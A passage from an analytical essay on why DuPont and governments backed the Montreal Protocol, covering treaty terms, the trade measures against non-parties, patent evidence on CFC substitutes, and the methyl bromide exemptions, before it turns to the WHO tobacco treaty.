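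DuPont stopped looking for substitutes at about this time. It had spent some $70 million on the search in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005), and had found several possible chemicals. Some were too toxic. Manufacturers thought the rest would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and no refrigerator maker would pay that while CFCs were legal. How close these chemicals were to being usable is still in dispute, but DuPont had no reason to develop them further unless it expected governments to restrict CFCs.

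In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which provided for joint research but did not limit CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. None of the models had predicted such a rapid loss. Scientists argued over whether CFCs or a natural process had caused it, and they had no firm evidence that CFCs were responsible until after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. But a "hole" in the sky frightened people more than a forecast of gradual decline. Wilson thought dramatic events of this kind could overcome a well-organised industry.

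CFC sales had also recovered by the mid-1980s, as growing demand for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam made up for the CFC sprays that Americans no longer bought.

### DuPont's decision, step by step

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, used atmospheric models to estimate what would happen if CFC production kept growing. Nearly every case they tested resulted in a significant loss of ozone. They concluded that the world should hold production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

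By then the EPA was demanding much more. Its officials said that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, expected strict American rules unless the industry acted to prevent them. DuPont first worked to persuade CFC users in the Alliance to support limits, and it let the Alliance announce its support before making its own announcement in September 1986.

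DuPont had proposed only a freeze, but it knew a freeze would probably lead to more. A company designing a new air conditioner would hesitate to build it around a chemical that might soon be scarce. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont therefore saw the freeze as the start of an orderly move to substitutes and had good commercial reasons to want one.

DuPont earned little from CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types. It expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much. The substitutes were difficult to make, and a plant for one of them would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few large companies could compete. DuPont had already done some of the research and was confident it could do the rest.

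An example with invented figures shows how a company could sell less and earn more. In the example, a substitute sells for seven times the price of a CFC but requires $400 million of new plant, which costs the company 15% of that sum, or $60 million, each year.

| | CFC | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes sold a year | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Price per kilogram | $1.50 | $10.50 |
| Running cost per kilogram | $1.40 | $8.00 |
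| Sales | $150 million | $420 million |
| Profit before paying for the new plant | $10 million | $100 million |
| Yearly cost of the new plant | none | $60 million |
| **Yearly profit** | **$10 million** | **$40 million** |

The company sells 60% less but makes four times the profit. It could lose 72% of its volume and still make as much profit as before.

The buyers are diffuse losers, who would each hardly notice the cost. Suppose a $600 refrigerator contains one kilogram of CFCs, in the cooling system and the insulation, and the substitute adds $9, or 1.5%, to the price. The buyers of 40 million refrigerators a year would together pay $360 million more, but any one of them is unlikely to start a campaign over $9.

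The profit, however, depends on limited competition and on a rule that covers most of the world. If new competitors brought the price down by just $1 a kilogram, the $40 million would disappear. And nobody will pay $10.50 for the substitute if they can still buy a CFC for $1.50. If only the United States had a rule, and DuPont could sell just 15,000 tonnes of the substitute, the company would lose $22.5 million a year on its new plant and still have to compete abroad with foreign companies selling cheap CFCs. DuPont therefore had reason to want a treaty, and to want it soon if American rules were coming anyway.

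Mostafa Tolba, then head of the UN Environment Programme, said that the industry supported the treaty partly because its CFC patents had run out. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not affected the decision. In any case, the thin profits on CFCs are enough to explain why the company would want something else to sell.

### DuPont's own explanation

DuPont gave a different account in its statement of September 1986. It said that current emissions posed no immediate danger and that measurements showed no lasting change in the world's total ozone over 20 years. But all the models predicted serious losses if emissions grew to three to five times their current level, and nobody could say what rate of growth would be safe. DuPont concluded that limiting emissions worldwide would be prudent while research continued. Joseph Glas, who ran its Freon division and signed the statement,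 maintained in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's views had evolved with the best available science.

DuPont opposed new rules while total CFC production was below its 1974 peak and changed its position after production had returned to that level. Its own scientists had just shown why growth in production mattered. A company that cared only about delay could have pointed to the dispute over the Antarctic ozone hole and asked for several more years of research.

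DuPont also said in the statement that limits raised questions of trade and "economic equity" that only joint action by countries could settle. It added that companies could introduce substitutes in volume within about five years if they had "the necessary incentives". This was probably partly a request for a rule that would create a market for substitutes. Environmental groups and the EPA used the claim to argue that a complete phase-out was possible.

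DuPont officials preferred to end CFCs over 20 to 30 years, whereas the EPA favoured doing so within about 10. Greenpeace's case study quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". On 4 March 1988, nearly six months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, DuPont's chairman Richard Heckert wrote to US senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". The company changed its mind later that month, when new measurements came out.

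Another explanation gives scientists most of the credit. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries changed the policies of the American government and DuPont, which forced other governments and companies to respond. This is hard to test against the commercial explanation, because bad news about ozone also gave DuPont's managers reason to expect regulation. The science may explain why DuPont accepted that production could not keep growing, but the company's business interests seem to better explain why it wanted the limits to be worldwide and gradual.

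Whatever the motive, DuPont's announcement ended what Falkner calls the industry's united front against international limits. Other companies did not immediately follow DuPont. European producers suspected that it had made a secret breakthrough and was trying to push them out of the market. They reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, but only one that left room for growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

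### Americans against Europeans

Negotiations on limits opened in December 1986. The United States wanted deep cuts, while the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union resisted them. Each side's position suited its own industry to some extent. American companies had already lost the spray market and feared further rules at home, whereas European companies still sold CFCs for sprays and faced no comparable threat from their own governments. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

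One dispute concerned the starting point for the cuts. Some American officials wanted credit for the reductions their country had made in the 1970s. Other governments refused, pointing out that the United States was still the largest consumer of CFCs. The final treaty measured every country's cuts from its 1986 level.

This favoured Europe. A country that still used CFCs in sprays could achieve much of its reduction by switching to pumps and other cheap alternatives, while the United States would have to cut its use in refrigeration, foam and electronics. The treaty also placed a single limit on a weighted total of five CFCs, so each country could begin with whichever uses were cheapest to end. European buyers therefore had little to fear from the first cuts, and the resistance probably came more from European producers, which could see from the American experience how losing the spray market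 would affect their profits.

Britain, the home of ICI, was the leading European opponent of limits. According to Haas's article, the Community's negotiating position was prepared by a committee of the past, present and next holders of its rotating presidency. When Britain's turn on the committee ended in 1987, the members were West Germany, Denmark and Belgium, all of which favoured strong controls. Britain could still block an agreement among the full membership, but it no longer helped to draft the Community's position.

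### Reagan's decision

The American government nearly abandoned its own proposal. The State Department and the EPA wanted to halve CFCs in two steps. Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, led a group of officials who doubted the science and worried about the cost. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that these officials reopened basic questions about the evidence early in 1987, while American diplomats were already negotiating abroad.

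But even if the opponents defeated a treaty, American companies might still face regulation. In June the Domestic Policy Council, a committee of cabinet members, warned Reagan that Congress and the courts might force the country to make cuts on its own. That would hurt American businesses in world markets without saving the ozone layer. The Senate had already passed a resolution asking for a treaty that would cut production by half.

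The Council of Economic Advisers was at first sceptical of regulation, but in May it strengthened the case for a treaty. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore 1987), a memo by one of the Council's three members, compared the costs and benefits for the United States.

| | Deaths from skin cancer avoided | Value of those lives | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze and 20% cut | 992,900 | $1,328 billion | at most $13 billion |
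| Further 30% cut | 78,700 | $106 billion | no figure given |

The benefits of the freeze and first cut were about 100 times the costs. The deaths counted are those the policy would prevent among Americans alive in 1987 or born by 2075. Each is valued at about $1.3 million on average, after the usual discounting of benefits far in the future. The table leaves out cataracts, nonfatal skin cancers and crop damage. Including them would have strengthened the case for controls.

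The estimate also had weaknesses, since it relied on uncertain models and assumed that people would not protect themselves better from the sun. Most of the deaths lay many decades ahead, when doctors might be much better at treating cancer. But even if Moore had overstated the benefits tenfold, they would still have been about 10 times the costs. The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) later examined several possible policies and reached a similar conclusion. It estimated that controls would prevent 1.2 million to 3.7 million deaths among Americans born before 2075, depending on how strict the controls were.

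The second cut would save far fewer lives than the first, and Moore wrote that its ratio of benefits to costs was "much smaller", though it still seemed worthwhile. Of the 11 departments and agencies whose views appear in the options memo for Reagan, only the State Department and the EPA wanted the cut to take effect unless governments voted to cancel it. Six wanted governments to vote in favour first, and three did not want to schedule it at all.

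The choice between these options mattered to industry as well as to diplomats. A chemical company would take a big risk by spending $400 million on a plant whose market depended on a vote several years later.

The Domestic Policy Council met on 20 May but did not settle the agencies' disagreements, according to *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Benedick, 1987), a briefing by the chief American negotiator. Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June that he did not yet have the answers. By 24 June he had approved every position that the State Department and the EPA supported, including the automatic second cut.

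Nobody knows exactly what persuaded Reagan. Benedick gave most of the credit to George Shultz, the Secretary of State, who had pressed for a presidential decision. DeCanio (2003) argues in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* that economic analysis played a significant part. Some historians think Reagan was also influenced by having had two skin cancers removed. Lee Thomas, who headed the EPA at the time, later told TIME that the president had been supportive, especially once it was clear that business backed the idea and that there was a market for alternatives.

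Thomas's recollection is the most direct evidence that DuPont's changing sides affected the president's decision. The options memo covered the science, the costs, Congress and foreign competition, but did not mention DuPont. The company could still have had some influence, since it announced its support for limits nine months before Reagan chose. But the EPA was already pressing for large cuts before DuPont changed its position, and DuPont had asked only for a freeze. DuPont's support may have made a treaty easier for a pro-business administration to accept, but the demand to cut CFCs by half came from others.

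### The 1987 terms

The United States, 23 other countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol that September. The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the original text, which set these limits for industrialised countries:

| From | Yearly limit on the five CFCs |
|---|---|
| 1 July 1989 | 100% of the 1986 level |
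| 1 July 1993 | 80% of the 1986 level |
| 1 July 1998 | 50% of the 1986 level |

The limits applied to both production and consumption. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so governments did not have to track every aerosol can and refrigerator. Factories could exceed the production limits slightly, partly to supply developing countries. The treaty required only a freeze, due in 1992, on halons, related chemicals used mainly to fight fires.

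The final cut would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for two-thirds of the CFCs that all parties consumed, voted to stop it. As with the whaling moratorium, opponents would need a large majority to lift the limit. The treaty allowed no reservations, so a government could not join and then exempt itself, as Norway had done with whaling.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person could delay each step by 10 years, as long as they stayed below that level. A country with a billion people could have used up to 300,000 tonnes a year, when world consumption was a little over a million tonnes. The treaty promised these countries help with substitutes but did not create a fund to pay for it.

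The treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 only if at least 11 countries, accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. Otherwise it would start 90 days after ratifications reached that level. This protected early joiners, since no country would have to cut its CFCs while most of the world market remained unregulated. The US Senate approved the treaty in March 1988, and it took effect on schedule.

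### Why staying out did not pay

Negotiators still had to deal with countries that might prefer not to join the treaty. The ozone layer protects everyone, so a country outside the treaty would benefit from other countries' cuts while continuing to use cheap CFCs. It might also attract manufacturers that wanted to avoid the limits. If enough countries stayed out, the cuts would achieve little.

The negotiators' answer was a set of non-party trade measures:

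- Within a year of the treaty taking effect, parties had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties.
- From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export CFCs to non-parties. Industrialised parties still could, but they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption. Every tonne they sold to an outsider would leave one tonne less for buyers at home.
- Parties would draw up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of them from non-parties unless they had formally objected to the list.
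- Within five years, parties would decide whether they could also restrict goods that factories had made with CFCs but that no longer contained any, such as electronics.

A country outside the treaty could escape most of the import bans if the parties agreed that it was obeying the limits. The trade measures were meant to take away the profit from staying out, as the Domestic Policy Council told Reagan. The council also wanted to make sure that joining would not hurt American companies. Only the Commerce Department had reservations, and it would accept trade restrictions if nothing else could protect American industry.

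Dugoua credits the economist Scott Barrett (1999) with arguing that these measures solved the enforcement problem, and Wagner (2016) with arguing that they also helped bring nearly every country into the treaty. The logic is easiest to see with invented numbers.

Suppose joining the treaty would cost a country $50 million a year because its factories would have to use more expensive chemicals. Its own cuts would bring it only $5 million a year in better health, since most of the benefit would go to people elsewhere. It would benefit from other countries' cuts whether it joined or not. Without trade measures, it would therefore lose $45 million a year by joining, however many others had already joined.

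Now suppose the country also earns $100 million a year by exporting refrigerators and similar goods, and that it would lose its sales to parties if it stayed out. Joining is worthwhile if

*$5 million + ($100 million × parties' share of its exports) > $50 million*,

which is true once the parties buy more than 45% of its exports. If they buy 30%, the country is still $15 million better off outside. If they buy two-thirds, it gains about $22 million by joining. Each new party makes staying out more expensive for the rest, so countries that would not have joined first may still join later.

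The trade measures therefore worked best in combination with the rule on ratification. Exporters could have ignored a trade ban by a few small countries, but by the time the treaty took effect, its members would account for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption and would probably be important customers for most exporters.

Parties also had good reason to carry out the threat. Banning CFC imports from countries outside the treaty protected their own producers, many of which had spare capacity. This made the sanction more believable than many others, because cutting off trade often hurts a government's own companies. For years, American officials had put off punishing Japan over whaling, partly because they could choose whether to certify the country. The Montreal Protocol required every party to ban these CFC imports, and producers such as DuPont would have complained if their governments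 had ignored that duty.

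## Ozone, 1987 to 1999: substitutes are developed and the cuts become a ban

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, no company had a ready replacement for the CFCs in refrigerators. Six months later, DuPont still estimated that alternatives for the most important uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Yet a common explanation of the treaty's success is that the industry already had substitutes and gave up little by accepting limits. Whether substitutes must come first matters for other bans. If they must, governments can only forbid what buyers are nearly ready to give up, but governments can act sooner if a binding limit can lead companies to develop substitutes.

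### The case that substitutes came first

Pielke (2012), in *The Real Lessons of Ozone Depletion*, states that innovation came before the treaty. His longer essay, *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* (Dialogue Earth), gives the evidence. DuPont chose the chemical HFC-134a as a replacement for Freon in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Immediately before and after the treaty was signed, the company applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives. Pielke concludes that DuPont backed regulation because it saw a business opportunity, which existed only because it had substitutes.

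The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a similar account in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). He writes that American companies changed their position in 1986 apparently because they had made significant progress on safe substitutes. In a sentence that Dugoua quotes, he says the companies "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives".

Economic theory seems to support the same conclusion. Scott Barrett argued in 1994 that many countries will join an environmental treaty only if cutting pollution is cheap, in which case they would make most of the cuts without a treaty. On this view, the Montreal Protocol succeeded because it required little of its members.

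### Known on paper, or ready for a factory

Chemists knew where to look for substitutes. A molecule of CFC-12, the usual coolant in refrigerators, contains two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does much less damage to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine. Inventors were patenting compounds from these two families, the HCFCs and HFCs, in the 1930s, and by 1987 chemical companies already made HCFC-22 on a large scale.

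But before a refrigerator maker could use a compound, somebody had to find out whether it was poisonous and how it behaved under pressure, and then make thousands of tonnes of it at a bearable cost. The compound also had to work in equipment designed for CFCs. Among patents mentioning the substitutes, for example, those on lubricants were rare before 1987 but became common afterwards. Dugoua calls the compounds "new-to-the-industry" rather than "new-to-the-world".

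Companies' statements at the time support this distinction. In April 1988 a DuPont spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times (*Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*) that the company expected to phase out most CFCs by the end of the century if it could develop nontoxic substitutes and a commercial process for making them. That August, The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that CFC users knew of no alternative as efficient and durable as CFCs. DuPont and the CFC users both had reasons to exaggerate the difficulty, so their statements are weak evidence by themselves.

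### Counting patents

Dugoua's 2025 study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* is the first quantitative test of the question. She listed 14 possible substitutes, 12 from a safety and environmental assessment of December 1988 and 2 from histories of the treaty. She then searched US patents and a large collection of scientific articles for every name of each molecule (HCFC-22 has 39 other names) and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles.

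The counts were low and nearly flat until 1987 and then climbed steeply. Chemical research might have been growing even without the treaty, so Dugoua needed similar molecules that had nothing to do with ozone for comparison. She used hazardous air pollutants, a category in American law that includes benzene and formaldehyde. Industry uses them in many of the same ways, and patents on them fall into similar technical classes. She chose the 28 whose counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987.

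Her main method compares how much each group changed:

*effect = (rise in the substitutes' count) − (rise in the pollutants' count)*

Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 new patents and 2.2 new articles a year. Dugoua estimates that between 1988 and 1992 the treaty added about 21 patents a year, an increase of almost 400%, and about 13 articles a year, an increase of more than 500%. The effect becomes statistically clear in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles, a plausible delay for research that had to start almost from scratch.

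These percentages are probably too high, because nearly 40% of the patents mention more than one of the substitutes and the method counts those patents once for each substitute. Dugoua also treated all 14 molecules as one, so that each patent counted only once, and compared them with a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of pollutants whose counts had closely matched the substitutes' before the treaty. She estimated 84 extra patents and 49 extra articles a year, increases of about 135% and 180%. Double counting less than doubles the number of patents, so it explains only part of the gap between the two methods. The lower estimates are safer to rely on.

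She also tested the European producers' suspicion of a secret American breakthrough. If companies had been holding back finished inventions, then once the treaty was signed they would have hurried to patent them before rivals could, causing a burst of applications in late 1987. Instead, monthly applications rose gradually, and the pattern was much the same for firms that had patented substitutes before as for firms that had not. Of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87% were new to the field. Patents on HFC-134a, the substitute central to Pielke's account, rose from about one a year to about 30.

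DuPont and its American competitor Allied are a partial exception. In the weeks after the signing, both applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on some technologies. But most of their patents came in 1989 or later.

The comparison cannot separate the treaty's effect from that of anything else that affected these 14 molecules but not the pollutants. By design, Dugoua's estimates include the effects of the treaty's later tightening and of the national laws that implemented it. They also include any effect of the March 1988 news that scientists had established CFCs as the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. That news came before the rise in patents was statistically clear, and it could have convinced companies that their governments would ban CFCs with or without a treaty.

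Dugoua checked whether consumers were responsible for the rise in patents. Six of the substitutes had only industrial uses, such as precision cleaning, and patents on almost all of them also rose sharply, so pressure from shoppers is an unlikely explanation. Fear of an American law remains a possible one, because it would have affected industrial chemicals too. Reagan's advisers had expected Congress or the courts to act if the treaty failed.

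The evidence suggests that promising candidate substitutes came before the treaty and that most of the work to make them usable came after it. Patent counts cannot show whether governments would have signed without any candidates. Pielke quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who called this a chicken-and-egg problem because there could be no substitutes without regulation, but many people thought there could be no regulation without the promise of substitutes.

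### DuPont announces an end to CFCs

New measurements created the first pressure to go beyond the 50% cut. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists that NASA had set up, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Existing models had predicted such losses only in the distant future.

DuPont's Mac McFarland was the only panel member from industry. As soon as the report came out, he and Joe Steed recommended that the company almost entirely stop making CFCs. Senior managers agreed within a week, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase them out completely. Glas, the head of its Freon division, urged governments to ratify the treaty faster and start considering stricter terms.

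One DuPont official later told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think this is less impressive than it sounds, because DuPont had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes. A manager at ICI, DuPont's British rival, said it had long been clear that CFCs would eventually disappear. DuPont's head of external affairs warned colleagues that another producer would take the credit if DuPont waited.

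The announcement was still a real change for DuPont's customers, some of whom had been its political allies for more than a decade. They owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed CFCs, and they worried about who would supply the chemicals. The announcement also made it clear that they should start redesigning their products.

### London and Copenhagen

In June 1990 governments met in London and turned the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000. The European Community, which had resisted deep cuts three years earlier, now wanted a clear timetable for ending CFCs. According to a study Sunstein quotes, ICI had also come to see more commercial opportunity in substitutes. Governments met again in Copenhagen in 1992 and brought the phase-out date forward.

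| | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CFCs** | Cut by half by 1998 | Zero by 2000 | Zero from 1996 |
| **HCFCs** | No limit | Non-binding aim to end them by 2040 | Phase-out by 2030 |
| **Methyl bromide** | No limit | No limit | Freeze |

These dates apply to industrialised countries. Speeding up the cuts for a chemical already in the treaty was fairly easy. According to *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, such an "adjustment" does not need ratification and takes effect within about six months.

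DuPont soon changed its estimate of what was possible. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaigning database of industry warnings. In October 1991 it adopted 1996 as its own deadline, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). DuPont said it was responding to new evidence that ozone was disappearing faster than expected. That may explain why it wanted to move faster, but its ability to do so suggests that the earlier warning was exaggerated or that nearly two years of research had made a large difference.

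Industrialised countries stopped producing halons, the firefighting chemicals, even sooner, by about the end of 1993, although halons had no perfect substitute. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, recounts that the treaty's halon experts could not at first agree on more than a 60% cut. But owners of halon systems held large stocks and used only a small part of what they bought to put out fires, so these countries could end production by avoiding unnecessary releases and managing the stocks better.

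Dugoua thinks the treaty worked as a ratchet. Governments first required only what companies thought they could manage, companies did research to comply, and the research made the next cut cheaper. An example with invented numbers shows how this could turn a partial cut into a ban. Suppose each kilogram of CFCs that a country gives up brings it $3 in better health. The cheapest cuts cost almost nothing, but the cost per kilogram rises by 6 cents with every percentage point, so the last kilogram would cost $6. The country will want to cut until

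*6 cents × percentage cut = $3*,

which gives 50%. If research halves the cost, the figure becomes 3 cents and the country will want to cut 100%.

Barrett's theory may be right that governments only ever agree to cheap cuts, but those cuts can make deeper ones cheap. But a country in this example would also want a complete ban if costs stayed the same and the benefit doubled to $6. Between 1987 and 1990, companies made progress on substitutes and scientists found that the damage was worse than they had thought, so nobody can say how much of the tightening came from innovation.

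### Paying developing countries

A complete phase-out would have failed if developing countries had not joined the treaty. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for more than 90% of its CFCs. The two countries' own consumption was small but growing fast. They also had less to gain, since skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin.

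At London, the industrialised countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries pay for the change. Sunstein puts the initial amount at $400 million. This is the kind of compensation that Oye and Maxwell recommend. The fund also gave countries a reason to join when the trade measures were not enough. In the earlier example, a country that sold 30% of its exports to members of the treaty was $15 million a year better off outside, so a grant of $20 million a year would make it worth joining.

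The donors had self-interested reasons to pay. EPA figures that Sunstein reproduces put the treaty's benefits to the United States at about $3.6 trillion, compared with $1.4 trillion if it cut CFCs alone. The cost to the country was $21 billion either way. These totals depend on guesses about skin cancer as far ahead as 2165. But even if the estimates were a thousand times too high, other countries' participation would still have been worth more to the United States than the entire fund. If the United States had been the only country to stop, the ozone layer would have thinned by 49% by 2100, compared with 50% if no country had stopped.

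Developing countries also wanted the right to make the new chemicals themselves. The industrialised countries promised to help them get the technology but refused to force companies to license it, so DuPont and its rivals kept control of their patents. Money from the fund could also create new customers for those companies. Grist, an environmental magazine, reports that the United States resisted attempts to make the fund favour non-fluorocarbon alternatives, which would have cost American producers sales.

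### Who gained and who lost

The big chemical companies expected to do well. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* quotes Glas as saying there was "tremendous market potential" when regulation was about to eliminate 70% of a $3 billion market. Small producers had worse prospects because they could not afford to develop the substitutes. By 1989 other companies had bought the three smallest American CFC makers. Small firms in developing countries also faced losing their business.

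Electronics manufacturers had used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and it was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. DuPont had assumed that many of its customers would switch to another of its chemicals, but the electronics manufacturers did not wait for a replacement. They switched to water-based cleaners or changed their processes so that the boards did not need cleaning. An environmental manager at one large electronics firm told Maxwell and Briscoe that the firm preferred "moving at our own pace".

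Makers of sprays and foams also moved away from CFCs faster than DuPont had expected. Greenpeace later promoted GreenFreeze, a refrigerator design that uses ordinary hydrocarbons as a rival coolant. The Rapid Transition Alliance says more than a billion of these refrigerators are now in use.

Losses of this kind could wipe out the profit that had made substitutes attractive. In the invented example of a company with a $400 million plant, the new chemical earned $40 million a year on sales of 40,000 tonnes. If sales fell to 24,000 tonnes, the profit would be zero.

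CFC prices were likely to rise as supplies shrank, so in 1990 Congress taxed CFCs to capture part of the windfall. It also limited HCFCs, which DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40% of the demand for CFCs. HCFCs contain chlorine, so they still damage ozone, though only 2% to 10% as much as CFCs. DuPont argued that the threat of a ban would discourage investment in HCFCs and make customers keep using CFCs for longer. Congress still voted to eventually ban HCFC-22, the most widely used HCFC.

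Maxwell and Briscoe still count DuPont and the other large producers among the winners. But much of what replaced CFCs did not come from CFC makers, which made the ban cheaper for users and less profitable for DuPont than its managers had hoped in 1986. A company's support for a limit depends on what it expects to earn, and DuPont committed itself before it could know what it would earn.

### Methyl bromide: the same treaty, with different losers

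Farmers inject methyl bromide into soil before planting to kill pests and diseases. Governments added it to the treaty in 1992, after scientists identified it as a serious threat to ozone. The treaty's experts calculated that ending its use by 2001 would do more for the ozone layer than any other measure still available. The United States used about 25,000 tonnes in 1991, almost 40% of the world total. Tomato growers in Florida and strawberry growers in California used half of the American total.

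At first the American government again asked for more than others would accept. Its own Clean Air Act required it to phase out any chemical that destroyed ozone this effectively, so it wanted the rest of the world to stop by 2000 as well. France and Israel, which had large producers, objected, and the Copenhagen meeting agreed only on a freeze. In 1997 governments set deadlines of 2005 for industrialised countries and 2015 for developing ones. The United States later moved its domestic deadline back to 2005, so its growers no longer feared having to stop before their foreign competitors.

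Governments also allowed exemptions for "critical" uses, and the United States asked for a great many. When other countries hesitated in 2003, an American delegate warned that refusal could "shatter the fragile coalition" that supported the treaty in the United States. The parties relented and allowed almost 10,000 tonnes for American strawberries and tomatoes in 2005. By 2009 the United States held more than 90% of the world's exemptions.

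Gareau's comparison with CFCs brings out four differences.

| | CFCs | Methyl bromide |
|---|---|---|
| **Substitutes** | Promising chemicals that needed years of work | In 1998 the treaty's experts reported alternatives for 95% of uses, but growers disputed this |
| **Users' losses** | Spread over many buyers, for whom CFCs were a small part of the cost | Concentrated on growers of a few crops |
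| **Producers' interests** | The largest could sell the replacements | They had no replacements to sell |
| **Grounds for exemption** | Health, safety or "the functioning of society" | "Significant market disruption", as judged by the government making the request |

If the experts were right, methyl bromide had better substitutes in 1998 than CFCs had in 1987, so having substitutes was not enough to make the phase-out go smoothly. The producers' commercial interests seem to have made a large difference. Methyl bromide producers sat on the expert committee that assessed alternatives, as CFC makers had on theirs, but they had nothing to gain by finding any. The historian Edward Parson, quoted by Gareau, reports that the organisers met the obstruction they had expected, but not encountered, from CFC producers.

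Growers had a stronger case than this suggests. Some experts still believed that only methyl bromide worked for strawberries, and a treatment that succeeds on a test plot may fail in another soil or climate. California's growers were also losing export markets to China, which already had six times their acreage. Gareau replies that labour and land costs mattered more to that competition than methyl bromide. He adds that the California Strawberry Commission funded the economists who predicted market disruption, while a separate study found that growers would ultimately bear only a fraction of the costs estimated in the American request.

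The producers, the users and the legal test all differed from the CFC case, so the comparison cannot show which of them caused the delay. The looser test itself resulted partly from the growers' influence, since governments had added the exemption for farming in 1995 in response to American opposition. The growers did not stop the phase-out entirely. By 2007 American exemptions had fallen to a little over 5,000 tonnes, about a fifth of the country's 1991 use, although fumigation of goods for quarantine and shipping remained outside the limits.

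## Tobacco, 1993 to 2003: a treaty agreed against a profitable industry

Cigarette makers were in a much stronger position in the 1990s than whalers or CFC producers had been when governments acted against them. Whaling had been shrinking for two decades, and DuPont earned little from its most common CFCs. Cigarettes were very profitable, more than a billion people smoked, and nicotine addiction kept them buying. In November 1998 the big American companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits over the cost of treating sick smokers. The largest companies immediately raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack, which passed much of the cost on to their customers.

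Smokers also lacked an alternative that most of them wanted. Nicotine gum and patches helped some people quit, but few smokers treated them as a lasting replacement. Tobacco companies had been working on alternatives since the 1960s. *Heated tobacco products*, an article on the industry's later devices, reports that R.J. Reynolds's Premier and Eclipse and Philip Morris's Accord and HeatBar all failed commercially. It suggests that the companies may have had legal reasons not to promote these products harder. Calling a new product safer would have amounted to admitting that cigarettes were dangerous, which would have helped the people suing them. Independent companies were the first to introduce e-cigarettes, which became popular only from about 2007.

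So cigarette companies in 2000, unlike DuPont in 1986, had no replacement they could hope to sell at a higher profit once governments restricted the old product.

### A treaty power that nobody had used

The World Health Organization (WHO) could draw up binding treaties from its foundation, but for decades it only advised governments on smoking. *Balancing science and political economy* dates its first tobacco resolution to 1970 and its first permanent tobacco programme to 1980.

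In 1993 Allyn Taylor, an international lawyer, was arguing that the WHO should start using its treaty power to improve health. She and Ruth Roemer, a professor of health law in California, decided to apply the idea to tobacco. Two years later they put several options to the WHO and recommended a framework convention with later protocols. Some WHO officials resisted, but in 1996 the World Health Assembly voted to go ahead. This history comes from *Origins of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Taylor, Roemer and Lariviere, 2005), in which Taylor and Roemer are describing their own achievement.

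The treaty's model came from environmental law. Taylor and Bettcher, in *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, recommended it as a binding approach that works in stages. The ozone agreements had worked this way, with a general convention first and limits on CFCs two years later. The risk is that governments take the first step and never take the second.

The project moved slowly until 1998, when Gro Harlem Brundtland, a doctor and former prime minister of Norway, became head of the WHO and made tobacco a priority. Formal negotiations opened in October 2000 and took six rounds.

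### Who stood to lose

Philip Morris, British American Tobacco (BAT) and Japan Tobacco dominated the international cigarette business, and were concentrated losers of the kind Olson described. Smoking was declining in many rich countries, so the companies needed to sell more elsewhere, and the treaty threatened to bring rich countries' advertising rules to the markets where sales were most likely to grow. Most of the people who would benefit were a diffuse group of children who had not started smoking and adults who would otherwise die of it decades later, and none of them could know that the treaty had saved them.

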